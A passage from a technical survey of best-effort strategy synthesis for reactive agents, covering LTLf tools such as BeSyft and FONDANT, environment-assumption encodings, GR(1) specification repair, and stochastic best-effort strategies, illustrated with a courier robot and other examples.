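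t′(Z, Y) = t(Z, Y) ∨ (¬w(Z) ∧ ∀X w(η(X, Y, Z)))

w′(Z) = ∃Y t′(Z, Y)

The first line adds a move if every environment choice then leads to a winning state. The condition ¬w(Z) ensures that the program records a state's moves only when it first adds that state, so the recorded moves lead to lower layers. The program stops when w no longer changes. For the cooperative game, the program replaces ∀X with ∃X.

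A further procedure turns t into a function that assigns an agent choice to every state. In a dead state no choice satisfies t, so the function's value there is a by-product of how the software builds the function.

De Giacomo and colleagues compared three ways of building the product in BeSyft:

- The first translates ¬E, E → φ and E ∧ φ separately.
- The second translates only E and φ, and derives the three automata from these, making each as small as possible.
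- The third also translates only E and φ, but uses a single product for all three games. Only the set of accepting states changes from game to game.

They tested these on a game with a binary counter. In each round the environment may request an increment, which the agent grants or ignores, and the agent's goal is to set every bit to 1. The assumption guarantees K requests in a row. An eight-bit counter that starts at zero needs 255 increments, so if only ten requests are guaranteed, the agent needs the environment to make more. The benchmark had 100 instances, with up to 10 bits and K up to 10, and a time limit of 1,000 seconds each.

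None of the three versions solved an instance with more than eight bits. At eight bits, the first two ran out of time when K was 8 or more, while the third solved all ten instances and was faster by orders of magnitude. Its product was larger than necessary, but shrinking the automata would have taken more time than it saved. Translating the formulas took most of the running time, and the cooperative game took less than 10%. On some instances the third version was even faster than ordinary synthesis, which had to translate E → φ as one long formula.

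The paper on planning domains introduced a second tool, BeSyftP. In the paper's benchmark, a robot had to put up to 8 objects in a row on a table with up to 1,000 locations while a person could interfere. The robot could never guarantee success. With one object, the general method, which writes the domain as a formula, handled at most 6 locations within the 1,200-second limit, while BeSyftP handled 1,000. Extra objects added more difficulty than extra locations, because they lengthen the goal as well as enlarging the domain. With 6 objects, BeSyftP handled at most 10 locations.

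De Giacomo and colleagues also timed versions that solved only the adversarial game or only the cooperative one. The adversarial version took 20–25% less time than BeSyftP, but it found no strategy for any instance. BeSyftP took 10–15% longer than the cooperative version, whose strategies may miss the goal even from a state where the agent could guarantee reaching it.

### Faster tools since 2025

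Recent work on ordinary synthesis can also help, because best-effort synthesis uses the same automata and adversarial game. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* deals with goals that arrive while the agent is working, such as a third parcel for the courier. The algorithm keeps the automaton for the old goal, moves its starting point to the current state and combines it with an automaton for the new goal. In tests, this was much faster than rewriting the old formula and translating it again. The algorithm detects when the agent can't guarantee both goals together, but De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues leave what to do then to future work. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) addresses slow translation differently, by building the automaton during the search.

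FONDANT, from September 2026, is the fastest of the best-effort tools compared here for goals of reaching a state where certain facts hold. To put the courier's goal in this form, the designer adds the facts "A delivered", "B delivered" and "rule unbroken", requires all three, and makes entering corridor X delete "rule unbroken".

FONDANT stores a strategy as a set of instructions, each with a set of facts, an action and a number. In any state, the agent follows the lowest-numbered instruction whose facts all hold. The planner solves the adversarial game first and stops as soon as it has covered the starting state. It looks for a cooperative solution only if the adversarial search fails.

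Aminof and colleagues compared FONDANT with an older tool, BeSyftP, on the 47 instances published with BeSyftP, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory per instance. FONDANT solved 46 and BeSyftP solved 34. On the 34 that both solved, they always gave the same result for whether success was guaranteed, possible or impossible.

| | FONDANT | BeSyftP |
|---|---|---|
| Instances answered, out of 47 | 46 | 34 |
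| Mean time on the 34 shared instances | 0.30 s | 75.0 s |
| Slowest shared instance | 0.79 s | 1,001.7 s |
| Mean time on seven small test problems | 0.24 s | 0.06 s |

BeSyftP was faster on the small problems because FONDANT spends a fixed amount of time on preparation. FONDANT took between 0.19 and 44.6 seconds to answer each of the twelve instances that only BeSyftP failed to answer. On the remaining instance, FONDANT ran out of memory while translating the input. BeSyftP is still useful for goals that don't fit FONDANT's format, because it accepts any LTLf goal.

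FONDANT can also prove that no guaranteed solution exists. Aminof and colleagues tested this on nine further problems where success was possible but not guaranteed, and FONDANT took at most 3.8 seconds to complete each proof. PR2, a leading planner for guaranteed solutions, either ran out of time or ruled out only plans up to a certain complexity. Another planner, FOND-SAT, timed out on all nine.

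Of the 46 best-effort instances that FONDANT answered, 36 had a guaranteed solution and 8 depended on the environment's help. In the other two, success was impossible from the start. FONDANT labels such instances "losing" and does not constrain the agent's actions.

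## Adding assumptions about the environment

A courier that has delivered to B and is waiting outside room A can't guarantee the second delivery, because the colleague may never come. If the designer knows that the colleague will eventually come, they can add the environment assumption E = F open, where "open" means "door A is open". Under this assumption, a courier that waits at the door is certain to deliver. If the assumption is false, the courier waits forever, as a best-effort courier might have done without it.

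A program can also suggest assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that starts from a goal the agent can't enforce and looks for a weak assumption that would make it enforceable. The assumption forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible and requires the environment not to neglect certain other moves for ever. For the courier, it is enough to require that the environment not neglect the move "open door A" for ever. The method shows only that the assumption would help, so the designer still has to check whether it is true.

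### Two encodings

Designers can combine an assumption E with a goal φ in two ways. The implication encoding gives the agent the goal E → φ (if E holds, then φ holds) and lets the environment do anything. The strategy encoding keeps the goal φ but considers only environment strategies that guarantee E whatever the agent does.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, studied the strategy encoding and observed that an LTL formula can serve as an assumption only if the environment has at least one strategy that guarantees it. "The courier never enters corridor X" does not qualify, since only the courier can ensure it.

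An assumption that contradicts the map fails too. If door A is permanently shut and the designer assumes F open, no environment strategy satisfies both the map and the assumption, so every courier strategy succeeds vacuously. The implication is also true on every run, because the assumption is always false. Under either encoding, a solver that skips the test would report success and might return a strategy that sends the courier straight into corridor X.

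If the assumption passes the test, the agent can guarantee success under one encoding exactly when it can under the other. A strategy that enforces E → φ achieves φ against every environment that guarantees E. If no agent strategy enforces E → φ, the environment has a strategy that guarantees E and makes φ fail, because one side always has a winning strategy in these games. The strategy encoding includes this environment, so the agent can't guarantee success under that encoding either. Designers can therefore use ordinary synthesis tools on the implication as long as a guarantee exists.

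### C-3PO at the space port

The encodings part when the agent can't guarantee success and the designer asks for a best effort instead. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with C-3PO, the droid from *Star Wars*. C-3PO is a prisoner at a space port, where it has to load boxes onto a cargo vessel. New boxes of varying weight may arrive at every step, and the droid can load at most 30 kg per step. It makes four assumptions, which together form E:

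- If the vessel has to leave before C-3PO has finished loading, the port dismantles the droid at the next step.
- If C-3PO stops loading while boxes are waiting, the port also dismantles it at the next step.
- The port never dismantles it for any other reason.
- If C-3PO sees Luke Skywalker, its rescue follows two steps later.

The goal is ¬dismantled U rescued. C-3PO can't guarantee this, because it controls neither the boxes, nor the vessel's departure, nor Luke's arrival.

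Under the strategy encoding, a best-effort C-3PO keeps loading unless it has already seen Luke, there are no boxes left, or the vessel has to leave. If it stopped in any other situation, it would certainly be dismantled.

Under the implication encoding, C-3PO can load nothing at the first step and still count as making its best effort. To see why, imagine a port that starts with 40 kg of boxes and reacts to the droid's first step as follows:

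- If C-3PO loads nothing, the port leaves it alone. This breaks the rule about idling, so E is false and E → φ is true.
- If C-3PO loads anything, the port announces that the vessel has to leave and dismantles the droid at the next step. At least 10 kg of boxes are still waiting, so the port has kept its rules. E is true, φ is false, and so E → φ is false.

Idling succeeds against this port and loading fails, so no strategy that starts by loading can dominate one that starts by idling. A strategy that starts by idling is therefore a best-effort strategy for E → φ if no other strategy that starts by idling dominates it. But if boxes are waiting at the start and the port follows its rules, the port dismantles a droid following this strategy right after the first step, so the strategy fails in every environment that C-3PO has reason to expect.

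The strategy encoding leaves this port out of the comparison, because a port that spares idle droids doesn't guarantee E.

The same construction can send the courier into corridor X. In an imagined building, door A stays shut if the courier waits, but the courier jumps to another floor if it drives into X. The jump contradicts the map, which is part of E, so E is false and the implication is true. Waiting therefore doesn't dominate entering X, but only because of a building that can't exist. The best-effort algorithm described earlier avoids this by requiring both E and φ in its cooperative game.

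### When the assumption fails during a run

Real environments sometimes break reasonable assumptions. Suppose the designer assumes that nobody shuts an open door. While the courier is on its way with both parcels, somebody shuts door B and opens it again a minute later. E is now false for the rest of the run, so every continuation satisfies E → φ. With E → φ as the goal, p(σ, h) = 1 for every strategy σ, so all actions tie again, this time at success instead of failure.

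This tie can do more damage than the original one. In a zero-value state, a courier has no chance of success to lose by entering corridor X. After the incident with door B, both deliveries are still possible, and a courier that enters X gives up both.

The strategy encoding doesn't help here. No environment that guarantees E could have produced this history, so the test for best effort doesn't apply to it. In an example by Aminof and colleagues, an environment that has sent a certain pattern of requests must then send one more request. If it doesn't, a best-effort agent "has no obligation to do anything" from then on.

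Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be far better.

An assumption such as F open can't fail in this way, because the colleague could still come later. The courier therefore never finds out that the assumption is false.

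### When the agent makes the assumption fail

An agent can satisfy an implication by making its first half false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. They also give a formal example with requests and grants, which can be restated with a courier that empties a mail tray. The designer assumes that staff will keep bringing parcels forever but will never put one in the tray until the courier has taken the previous one. The courier's goal is to take each parcel at the next step. If the courier never takes the first parcel, staff must either stop bringing parcels or put a second one in the tray too early. Either one violates the assumption, so the courier satisfies the implication by doing nothing.

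Many robotics tools use GR(1), a fragment of LTL that is much faster to solve than the full language. Its formulas consist of assumptions and guarantees, each made up of initial conditions, rules for single steps and conditions that must hold again and again. These tools usually read the implication more strictly, requiring the agent to follow its step rules for at least as long as the environment follows its own. The idle courier breaks its step rule first, so this cheat no longer works. Bloem and colleagues show that it works again if the goal is only to take each parcel eventually, because no single step then breaks the goal.

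A designer can test for such cheats before deployment by asking whether the agent can force the assumption to fail. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool that runs this test on robot specifications and distinguishes failures the agent can force from the start from those it can force only from some later state. The mail-tray assumption fails the test, but C-3PO's passes because the port can always follow its own rules. The test therefore protects designers who want a guarantee, but passing it doesn't make the implication safe for best effort.

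### What a good controller should do

Bloem and colleagues set out four requirements:

- Be correct: meet the goal whenever the assumption holds.
- Don't be lazy: meet the goal as well as possible even when the assumption fails.
- Never give up: where success depends on the environment, try to succeed anyway.
- Cooperate: let the environment keep the assumption, and help it if possible.

Ordinary synthesis from E → φ meets only the first. Bloem and colleagues explain the differences by scoring the four ways a run can end. Only the order of the scores within each column matters.

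| How the run ends | Plain implication | Rewards the goal regardless | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds, goal met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption fails, goal met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumption holds, goal missed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption fails, goal missed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column gives the courier a reason to deliver its parcels after somebody has shut door B. However, it still ranks the coach who injures a player above the one who loses honestly, and only the cooperative column ranks sabotage last.

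The survey compares eleven approaches, and none meets all four requirements. According to the survey, best-effort strategies are correct and never give up. But they can still be lazy once an assumption has failed, as in the examples above.

### Expected and exceptional environments

A designer can reduce the harm from a failed assumption by adding a second, weaker one. *Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) proposes one specification for expected behaviour and another that also admits exceptions such as faults. The agent must guarantee the goal in every expected environment and make a best effort in the exceptional ones.

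In their example, a robot has to get from the lobby to the roof. It starts at the main lift with enough battery for 20 steps, and the service lift is 11 steps away. Either lift will take it to the roof and recharge it on the way. The robot expects the main lift to arrive within 5 steps of calling it, but knows nothing about when the service lift will come. In exceptional cases, one of the lifts may be out of order.

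A robot that waits at the main lift until its battery runs out is certain to succeed in the expected environments, but it fails if the main lift is out of order. A robot that leaves for the service lift immediately makes a best effort in the exceptional environments, but it is no longer certain to succeed in the expected ones. A robot that waits between 5 and 8 steps before leaving satisfies both requirements.

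Dominance doesn't rank leaving after 5 steps against leaving after 8, even though the main lift is obviously out of order by step 5, because the specification allows the service lift's timing to depend on what the robot does. The service lift might come at step 19 for a robot that leaves after 8 steps, just as the robot gets there, and at step 22 for one that leaves after 5, when its battery is already flat.

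Aminof and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can guarantee the goal in the expected environments, some strategy does so and is also best-effort among all strategies in the exceptional ones. Any strategy with the guarantee qualifies if no other strategy with the guarantee dominates it in the exceptional environments. If some other strategy did dominate it there, that strategy would also succeed in every expected environment, because the exceptional specification includes them all. It would then have the guarantee too, which contradicts the assumption that no strategy with the guarantee dominates the first.

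This result depends on the strategy encoding. Aminof and colleagues construct a case where the agent satisfies the implication for the expected environments by eventually letting go of a button, which falsifies the assumption. Best effort for the goal requires holding the button down forever, so no strategy satisfies both.

For the courier, the expected specification might be that nobody shuts an open door, and the exceptional one that people may open and shut doors at any time. The courier then still has to keep success possible after the incident with door B. The tie returns if something happens that even the exceptional specification excludes, so that specification should exclude as little as possible.

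### Assuming that others pursue their own goals

Sometimes the designer knows what another agent wants but not what it will do. For such cases, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, proposed assuming that the other agents use only strategies that are admissible for their own goals. The designer then looks for an admissible strategy that succeeds against all such strategies.

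Suppose room A is the colleague's office, and the colleague's goal is to get into it at some point. Never opening the door is then a dominated strategy, so the designer can expect the door to open without assuming it separately. A courier that waits at the door succeeds against every admissible colleague.

*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) compares the assume-admissible rule with the implication in a game with five states. The first player wants to visit state 4 again and again, and the second wants to visit state 3 again and again. If the first player only has to satisfy the implication, it can begin by moving to state 5, from which neither player can succeed. This satisfies the implication because the second player misses its goal. The assume-admissible rule excludes this move because it is dominated by moving to state 2, which leaves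 the first player a chance of success.

The assume-admissible rule also lets designers choose a solution for each side separately, because any combination of these solutions works. In the original paper's main example, a scheduler has to answer requests from its environment, and neither side can guarantee its own goal. Several older rules, by contrast, accept a solution in which the two sides follow one fixed sequence of requests and answers and sabotage each other after any deviation. If the environment is a device driver, the scheduler would stop serving it for making requests in a different order.

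The rule adds nothing when the other agent can enforce its own goal, because that agent's admissible strategies are then exactly the ones that enforce it, as in the strategy encoding. The rule is most useful when each side depends on the other. It requires the designer to know the other agent's goal, and a forgetful colleague may use a dominated strategy. It also doesn't remove ties in dead states. Once two overdue requests have made the scheduler's goal impossible, the published strategy lets the scheduler "behave arbitrarily".

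### Repairing the specification at run time

Designers can't foresee every exception, so some systems change the specification when an assumption fails. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes such a system for GR(1). A monitor checks every observed step against the assumptions about single steps. If a step breaks one of them, the program weakens that assumption just enough to allow the step and synthesises a new strategy from the current state. If no strategy can guarantee the task under the weaker assumption, the program searches for new skills, such as another route, by making random changes to the robot's existing ones. A motion planner then tries to carry out the new skills.

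Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the system on a mobile robot with an arm, which had to take a cup to an assembly table when the cup was full and back to a loading table when it was empty. They broke an assumption three times during one run.

| What happened | New skills | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot was about to put a block | Put the block where the stone had been | 16 s |
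| The cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | Two moves back to the loading area | 10.7 s |
| A cone appeared in the robot's path | Three moves along other routes | 95 s |

Weakening the assumption took at most half a second each time, and synthesising the new strategy took less than three seconds. The robot completed its task after each interruption, but this was a single run, so it doesn't establish a success rate. The method can't help if the failed assumption has already made the robot break a safety rule, for example when an obstacle moves into the region where the robot is standing. It also can't compensate for unreliable motors or sensors.

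When no new skills exist, the program has to weaken the goal as well. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for learning agents with a shield, a program that overrides any action that would make the specification unenforceable. When an assumption fails, the system first weakens the assumption. If the agent can no longer guarantee its goals, the system works out how the environment could defeat the agent and uses this to decide which goals to weaken.

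They tested the system on the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater. In the test, the submarine used two per step once the supply had fallen to 48 out of 64 units. In the repair shown in the paper, the system dropped the old oxygen assumption and two of the goals about reaching divers, but kept the rule against running out of oxygen.

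A fixed shield based on the original specification never kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in the test, and it scored 0 on average. The adaptive shield always did, and it averaged 58.8. A shield that Georgescu and colleagues had repaired in advance averaged 75.6, but the difference is within the margin of error, as each shield had only five training runs. Two standard methods for safe learning also kept the submarine supplied every time, but they were so cautious that they averaged only 20.0 and 22.5. Success in this test meant only having enough oxygen, so the adaptive shield could give up on some of the divers without that counting as failure.

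Their other test shows that logic alone can't determine which goal to weaken. A pump in a mine has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the designers assumed that the two never occur together. When they did, the repair kept the methane rule and weakened the pumping rule to apply only when there was no methane. Georgescu and colleagues justify this choice by the danger of an explosion. A program given only the formulas could just as well have kept the pump running.

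A repair can also weaken the specification too much. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that replacing all assumptions and guarantees with "true" is technically a solution. The result admits everything the environment has done, but it also allows the agent to do anything. The paper therefore seeks repairs that keep as much of the original specification as possible.

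A robot in traffic may not have time to change its specification. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) presents a method that does most of the work before deployment, by computing a library of strategies. Monitors then choose among them according to how the environment behaves. The choice provably converges to the best response, but the library can be exponentially large.

### Choosing an encoding

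1. Check that the environment can guarantee the assumption, including the map, whatever the agent does. If it can't, reword the assumption before using either encoding.
2. Try to enforce E → φ with an ordinary synthesis tool. If this works, the implication is good enough for as long as the assumption holds.
3. If it doesn't work, use the strategy encoding and compute a best-effort strategy for φ. Don't compute one for E → φ.
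4. If the environment could visibly break the assumption, add an exceptional specification that rules out only what is physically impossible.
5. If success depends on other agents whose goals are known, try the assume-admissible rule before inventing assumptions about their behaviour.
6. If the program may repair the specification at run time, list the rules that it must never weaken.

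## Best effort when outcomes are random

A designer who assumes that a colleague will eventually open door A is usually thinking of chance. People walk past, and sooner or later one of them has a key. They aren't working against the courier, but nobody has measured how often they come by. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst case may be too cautious.

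Planning researchers have long used chance in this way. A strong-cyclic plan may contain loops such as "try the door, wait, try again", and it reaches its goal with probability 1 if every attempt has some fixed chance of working. Such a plan exists only where success with probability 1 is possible. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues extended the idea to all other cases in *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (2022). They also explain why a simple fairness assumption, that an action repeated forever eventually has each of its possible effects, can replace chance for goals of reaching a target but not for LTL and LTLf goals in general.

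### Certain, possible or hopeless

In their opening example, somebody offers an agent money that it can use only to place one of two bets. Either bet could win, but the agent doesn't know which is more likely to, so it can't work out an optimal strategy. If its goal is to win money, it should still accept the offer and place one of the bets.

With p(σ, h) again standing for the probability that σ succeeds after the history h, the value of σ at h is

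- +1 if p(σ, h) = 1,
- −1 if p(σ, h) = 0,
- 0 otherwise.

A strategy is stochastic best-effort if, after every history it can produce, no other strategy has a higher value. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 when possible, and otherwise with positive probability when possible. Refusing the money has value −1 and placing either bet has value 0, so both bets qualify.

This is the adversarial value test with "against every behaviour of the environment" replaced by "with probability 1". The change matters for a courier waiting outside room A to make its last delivery. If a colleague has at least some fixed positive chance of opening the door each minute, waiting succeeds with probability 1, so a stochastic best-effort courier must wait or choose another strategy that succeeds with probability 1.

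Best effort can also require less when outcomes are random. Under adversarial best effort, a courier that can break down door A must eventually do so if nobody comes, but under stochastic best effort it never has to, because waiting is already enough.

### How these strategies relate to optimal ones

Every optimal strategy is stochastic best-effort. The proof, like the one for admissible strategies, improves a strategy that isn't best-effort. If σ isn't stochastic best-effort, it can produce some history h after which another strategy σ′ has a higher value. Switching to σ′ at h raises the probability of success after h. Since h occurs with positive probability, the overall probability of success rises too, so σ wasn't optimal.

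A stochastic best-effort strategy need not be optimal. Aminof and colleagues describe an agent that has one attempt at its goal and can choose between two actions, which succeed with probability 7/10 and 1/10. Only the first action is optimal, but both are stochastic best-effort because neither is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

This tolerance disappears when success with probability 1 is possible. The stochastic best-effort strategies are then exactly the ones that achieve it. The highest value at the start is +1, so a stochastic best-effort strategy must have that value. Conversely, a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 from the start must also do so after every history it can produce, because a positive chance of failing after any of them would bring its overall probability of success below 1.

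Stochastic best-effort strategies always exist, even when no strategy is optimal. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can wait or make its only attempt, which succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(2n + 3) after n steps of waiting. This probability starts at 1/3 and rises towards 1/2 without reaching it. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever is certain to fail, so there is no best time to act. Any strategy that waits a fixed number of steps and then acts is still stochastic best-effort, since no strategy can do better than the value 0. The general existence proof adapts the one for adversarial best effort.

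### One strategy for many sets of probabilities

The three values depend on much less information than the probabilities themselves. Aminof and colleagues use this to compute a strategy when the designer knows only what can happen:

1. For every state and action, list the possible outcomes.
2. Give each of them a positive probability. With k possible outcomes, for example, each can get 1/k.
3. Compute an optimal finite-memory strategy for the resulting MDP, using the product with the goal's automaton.
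4. Use this strategy in any environment with the same possible outcomes.

The result is stochastic best-effort in all of these environments, under conditions explained below. If it succeeds with probability 1 in one of them, it does so in all of them.

Once the agent follows a finite-memory strategy, the product becomes a finite graph in which only chance determines the next state. With probability 1, the run eventually enters a bottom component, which is an end component in which the agent has no choices left. The states in that component determine whether the run succeeds. The probability of success is 1 if every reachable bottom component leads to success, 0 if none does, and in between if only some do. Changing a transition probability from 0.9 to 0.2 doesn't change which of these cases applies, because the same components remain reachable.

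In the building where a colleague may open door A after any of the courier's actions, the designer could set the probability of this to 1/2. The optimal strategy then delivers both parcels with probability 1 from all 19 states in which the courier hasn't broken the corridor rule. The same strategy still does so if the true probability is 1/1,000, although a courier at the door then waits 1,000 steps on average instead of two.

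Equal probabilities are convenient but can waste information. In the example with 7/10 and 1/10, they give both actions a success probability of 1/2, so the program may return the worse one. A designer who has rough estimates should use those in step 2 instead. The resulting strategy is optimal if the estimates are accurate, and it is still stochastic best-effort if they are wrong but the list of possible outcomes is right. No strategy can guarantee more than this across all environments, because swapping the figures 7/10 and 1/10 makes the other action optimal.

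An error in the list itself is more serious. If nobody who passes room A has a key, the courier will wait for an event that can't happen, and the guarantee of success with probability 1 no longer holds.

### The conditions

The transfer from one environment to another depends on three conditions, and Aminof and colleagues give a counterexample for each.

**Bounded probabilities.** Whenever an outcome is possible, its probability must be at least some fixed ε > 0. If a colleague comes with probability 1/3 each minute, a courier that keeps waiting succeeds with probability 1. If the probabilities are instead 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, as might happen in an office that empties during the evening, the same courier succeeds with a probability of only about 0.44.

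**The possible outcomes must depend only on the current state and action**, though their probabilities may change over time. For example, one door might open only if the courier knocks in the first minute, and another only if it knocks later. Listing the outcomes of knocking as "the door opens" and "the door stays shut" covers both doors, but a courier that knocks once, immediately, succeeds at the first and fails at the second.

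**Finite memory.** The counterexample is a random walk. In each round, the agent moves left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. The agent can then stop, which achieves the goal, or play another round. A needlessly complicated strategy starts a counter at 1, subtracts 1 after each move left, adds 1 after each move right, and stops when the counter reaches 0.

If p is at least 1/2, the counter reaches 0 with probability 1. (The 2022 paper prints this inequality backwards, but its 2023 successor prints it correctly.) If p is smaller, the probability is p/(1 − p), which is 1/3 for p = 1/4. An agent that stops after the first round always succeeds. The counting strategy is therefore stochastic best-effort for p = 3/4 but not for p = 1/4, even though the same moves are possible in both cases.

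The counterexample works only if the counter has no upper limit. If the counter stopped rising at 100, a long enough series of moves left would eventually bring it down to 0 with probability 1, whatever the value of p, though this could take an enormous number of rounds when p is small. Real robots have finite memory, so for them the other two conditions are more likely to fail.

### Borel goals

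*Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) generalised the theory to goals that are Borel sets of runs, the sets to which probability theory can assign a probability in the usual way. A cone is the set of all runs that begin with a given history, and a Borel set is any set that can be built from cones by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Every LTL formula describes a Borel set. So does "at some point the run has moved left more often than right", which no finite automaton can check, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

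The 2023 paper defines stochastic best effort by dominance. One strategy dominates another if it has at least as high a probability of success in every environment with the same possible outcomes, and a higher one in at least one of them. A strategy is stochastic best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. When the environments include all those with the same possible outcomes, this is equivalent to two conditions on every history the strategy can produce:

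- If some strategy succeeds with probability 1 in all the environments, this one does too.
- If some strategy has a positive probability of success in at least one environment, this one does too, though possibly in a different environment.

The proof explains why an action with a 1/10 chance of success isn't necessarily ruled out by one with a 7/10 chance. Suppose that σ₁ and σ₂ choose different moves after h, that σ₁ might fail from there and that σ₂ might succeed. By a version of the Lebesgue density theorem, a result from measure theory, there is a longer history h′ under σ₂ after which its probability of success is as close to 1 as desired. Aminof and colleagues then construct an environment in which every random step along h′ is almost certain to follow h′, so σ₂ almost always succeeds. σ₁ leaves this path at h, so the changes after that point don't help it, and its chance of failing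 remains. When each strategy might succeed and might fail, then, neither can dominate the other.

A stochastic best-effort strategy provably exists for every Borel goal. The 2022 definition, applied to all environments at once, can't guarantee that such a strategy exists. Consider an agent whose first action chooses between two random walks, and whose goal is for the walk to have moved left more often than right at some point. In one environment, the first walk moves left with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. In another environment, these probabilities are swapped. Choosing the walk that favors left succeeds with probability 1, and choosing the other succeeds with probability 1/3. No strategy chooses the walk that favors left in both environments, so none attains the highest value in both, but neither choice dominates the other. For LTL goals and finite-memory strategies,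 the two definitions agree under the earlier conditions.

For LTL goals with bounded probabilities, finding such a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is adversarial best-effort synthesis. Finding one is no harder than finding an optimal strategy when the probabilities are known. The procedure above gives the upper bound, which also holds when the possible outcomes depend on the past, as long as a finite-state machine can keep track of them.

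Aminof and colleagues prove the lower bound by encoding the answer to a hard yes-or-no question in the agent's first move. They can't encode it in whether a stochastic best-effort strategy exists, because one always does. They give the agent two opening moves, "plus" and "minus", and build the environment so that "plus" allows success with probability 1 exactly when the answer is yes, and "minus" exactly when it is no. A stochastic best-effort strategy has to open with the move that allows success with probability 1, so its first move reveals the answer.

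### When every strategy has probability zero

In a zero-value state, every strategy has the value −1, so every strategy is stochastic best-effort, but one can still be better under the adversarial test. Faella's game of trying again or giving up is an example. The agent has to return to s₀ infinitely often, but each attempt may send it to s₂ permanently.

Under adversarial dominance, trying forever ranks above the alternative, but against a fair coin both succeed with probability 0. The same is true whenever each return has probability at most 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0, since the chance of n returns is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0.

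The tie also depends on the bound. Suppose the agent improves with practice, so its attempts fail with probabilities 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. The probability that it never fails is then about 0.56. If the set of environments includes this one, the 2023 definition also rules out giving up.

| Test | Giving up | Trying for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial dominance | Dominated | Best-effort |
| Random outcomes, probabilities bounded | Best-effort | Best-effort |
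| Random outcomes, no bound | Dominated | Best-effort |

None of these tests helps a courier at a permanently shut door. Every optimal strategy is stochastic best-effort, including the one for the original building that drives into corridor X in 19% of runs.

### When the probabilities lie within known limits

Designers often know which outcomes are possible and roughly how likely they are, but not their exact probabilities. If one action succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and another with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the first is clearly better, although both have the value 0. The dominance proof for unknown probabilities fails here because no environment within these limits makes the second action almost certain to succeed.

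Abate and colleagues study such cases with robust MDPs, which give a set of allowed probabilities instead of exact ones. The goals in these models are sums of discounted rewards, not temporal formulas. Designers usually choose a strategy with the best worst-case result, but several strategies may tie for it. If the chance that a colleague opens door A lies between 0 and 0.2 per minute, and the courier earns a reward only for completing the delivery, every strategy has a worst-case reward of 0. They therefore require a strategy that has the best worst-case result and that no other strategy dominates across the allowed probabilities. This rules out driving into X, because waiting does better whenever the chance is above 0. They prove that such a strategy always exists when the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the other states.

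Their algorithm first finds the strategies with the best worst case, then keeps those with the best result under the most favourable probabilities. If several remain, it compares how quickly their results change as the probabilities move away from these extremes.

They also tested what PRISM does with such ties. An agent had to cross a slippery grid in as few steps as possible, and each move came in two versions. One slipped with a fixed probability, and the other with a probability that might be lower but never higher. Both versions had the same worst case, so PRISM tended to keep the one it found first. It chose the better version in 21–23% of states when that version came last in the model, and in 85–90% when it came first. Adding a second round of value iteration for the most favourable case raised the share to 100% every time. On a grid with 10,000 states, the second round added about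 11% to the running time.

### Choosing between the tests

If the designer trusts the probabilities, maximising the satisfaction probability is better than asking only for stochastic best effort, which allows a strategy with a 1/10 chance of success even when 7/10 is possible. If the designer doubts the estimates, maximising is still worthwhile, because the resulting strategy is stochastic best-effort even if they are wrong. If the designer knows limits on the probabilities, the robust method makes better use of that information.

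Adversarial best effort is safer when the environment may react to the agent's strategy, or when a supposedly possible event may never happen. It also suits goals that have probability 0 but aren't strictly impossible. Some environments call for both adversarial and probabilistic reasoning. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) uses a model in which an action leads to one of several sets of states. The probability of each set is known, but the probabilities of the states within it are not. For example, door A is shut with probability 0.1, and if it is shut, a colleague might or might not open it.

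For a goal that a finite run can complete, such as the courier's, one strategy can pass both the adversarial and the stochastic test. Faella suggests this combination for some applications. The strategy guarantees success wherever the agent can enforce it and is optimal for the estimated probabilities everywhere else. The drawback is that a courier able to break down door A must do so, even if a colleague is almost certain to arrive within the hour. A designer who would rather rely on the colleague should use the stochastic test alone.

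## Ranking the ways of failing

When door A is permanently shut, every strategy passes every test of effort described so far. A courier that takes its other parcel to room B passes, and so does one that parks in front of the fire exit with both parcels on board. A designer who prefers the first courier needs a second objective that distinguishes between failed runs.

Lacerda and colleagues build this objective from the formula's automaton, which records partial success even when complete success is out of reach. Their method ranks strategies in three steps:

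1. Maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.
2. Among the strategies that do so, maximise the expected progress through the automaton.
3. Among the strategies still left, minimise the expected cost, such as time.

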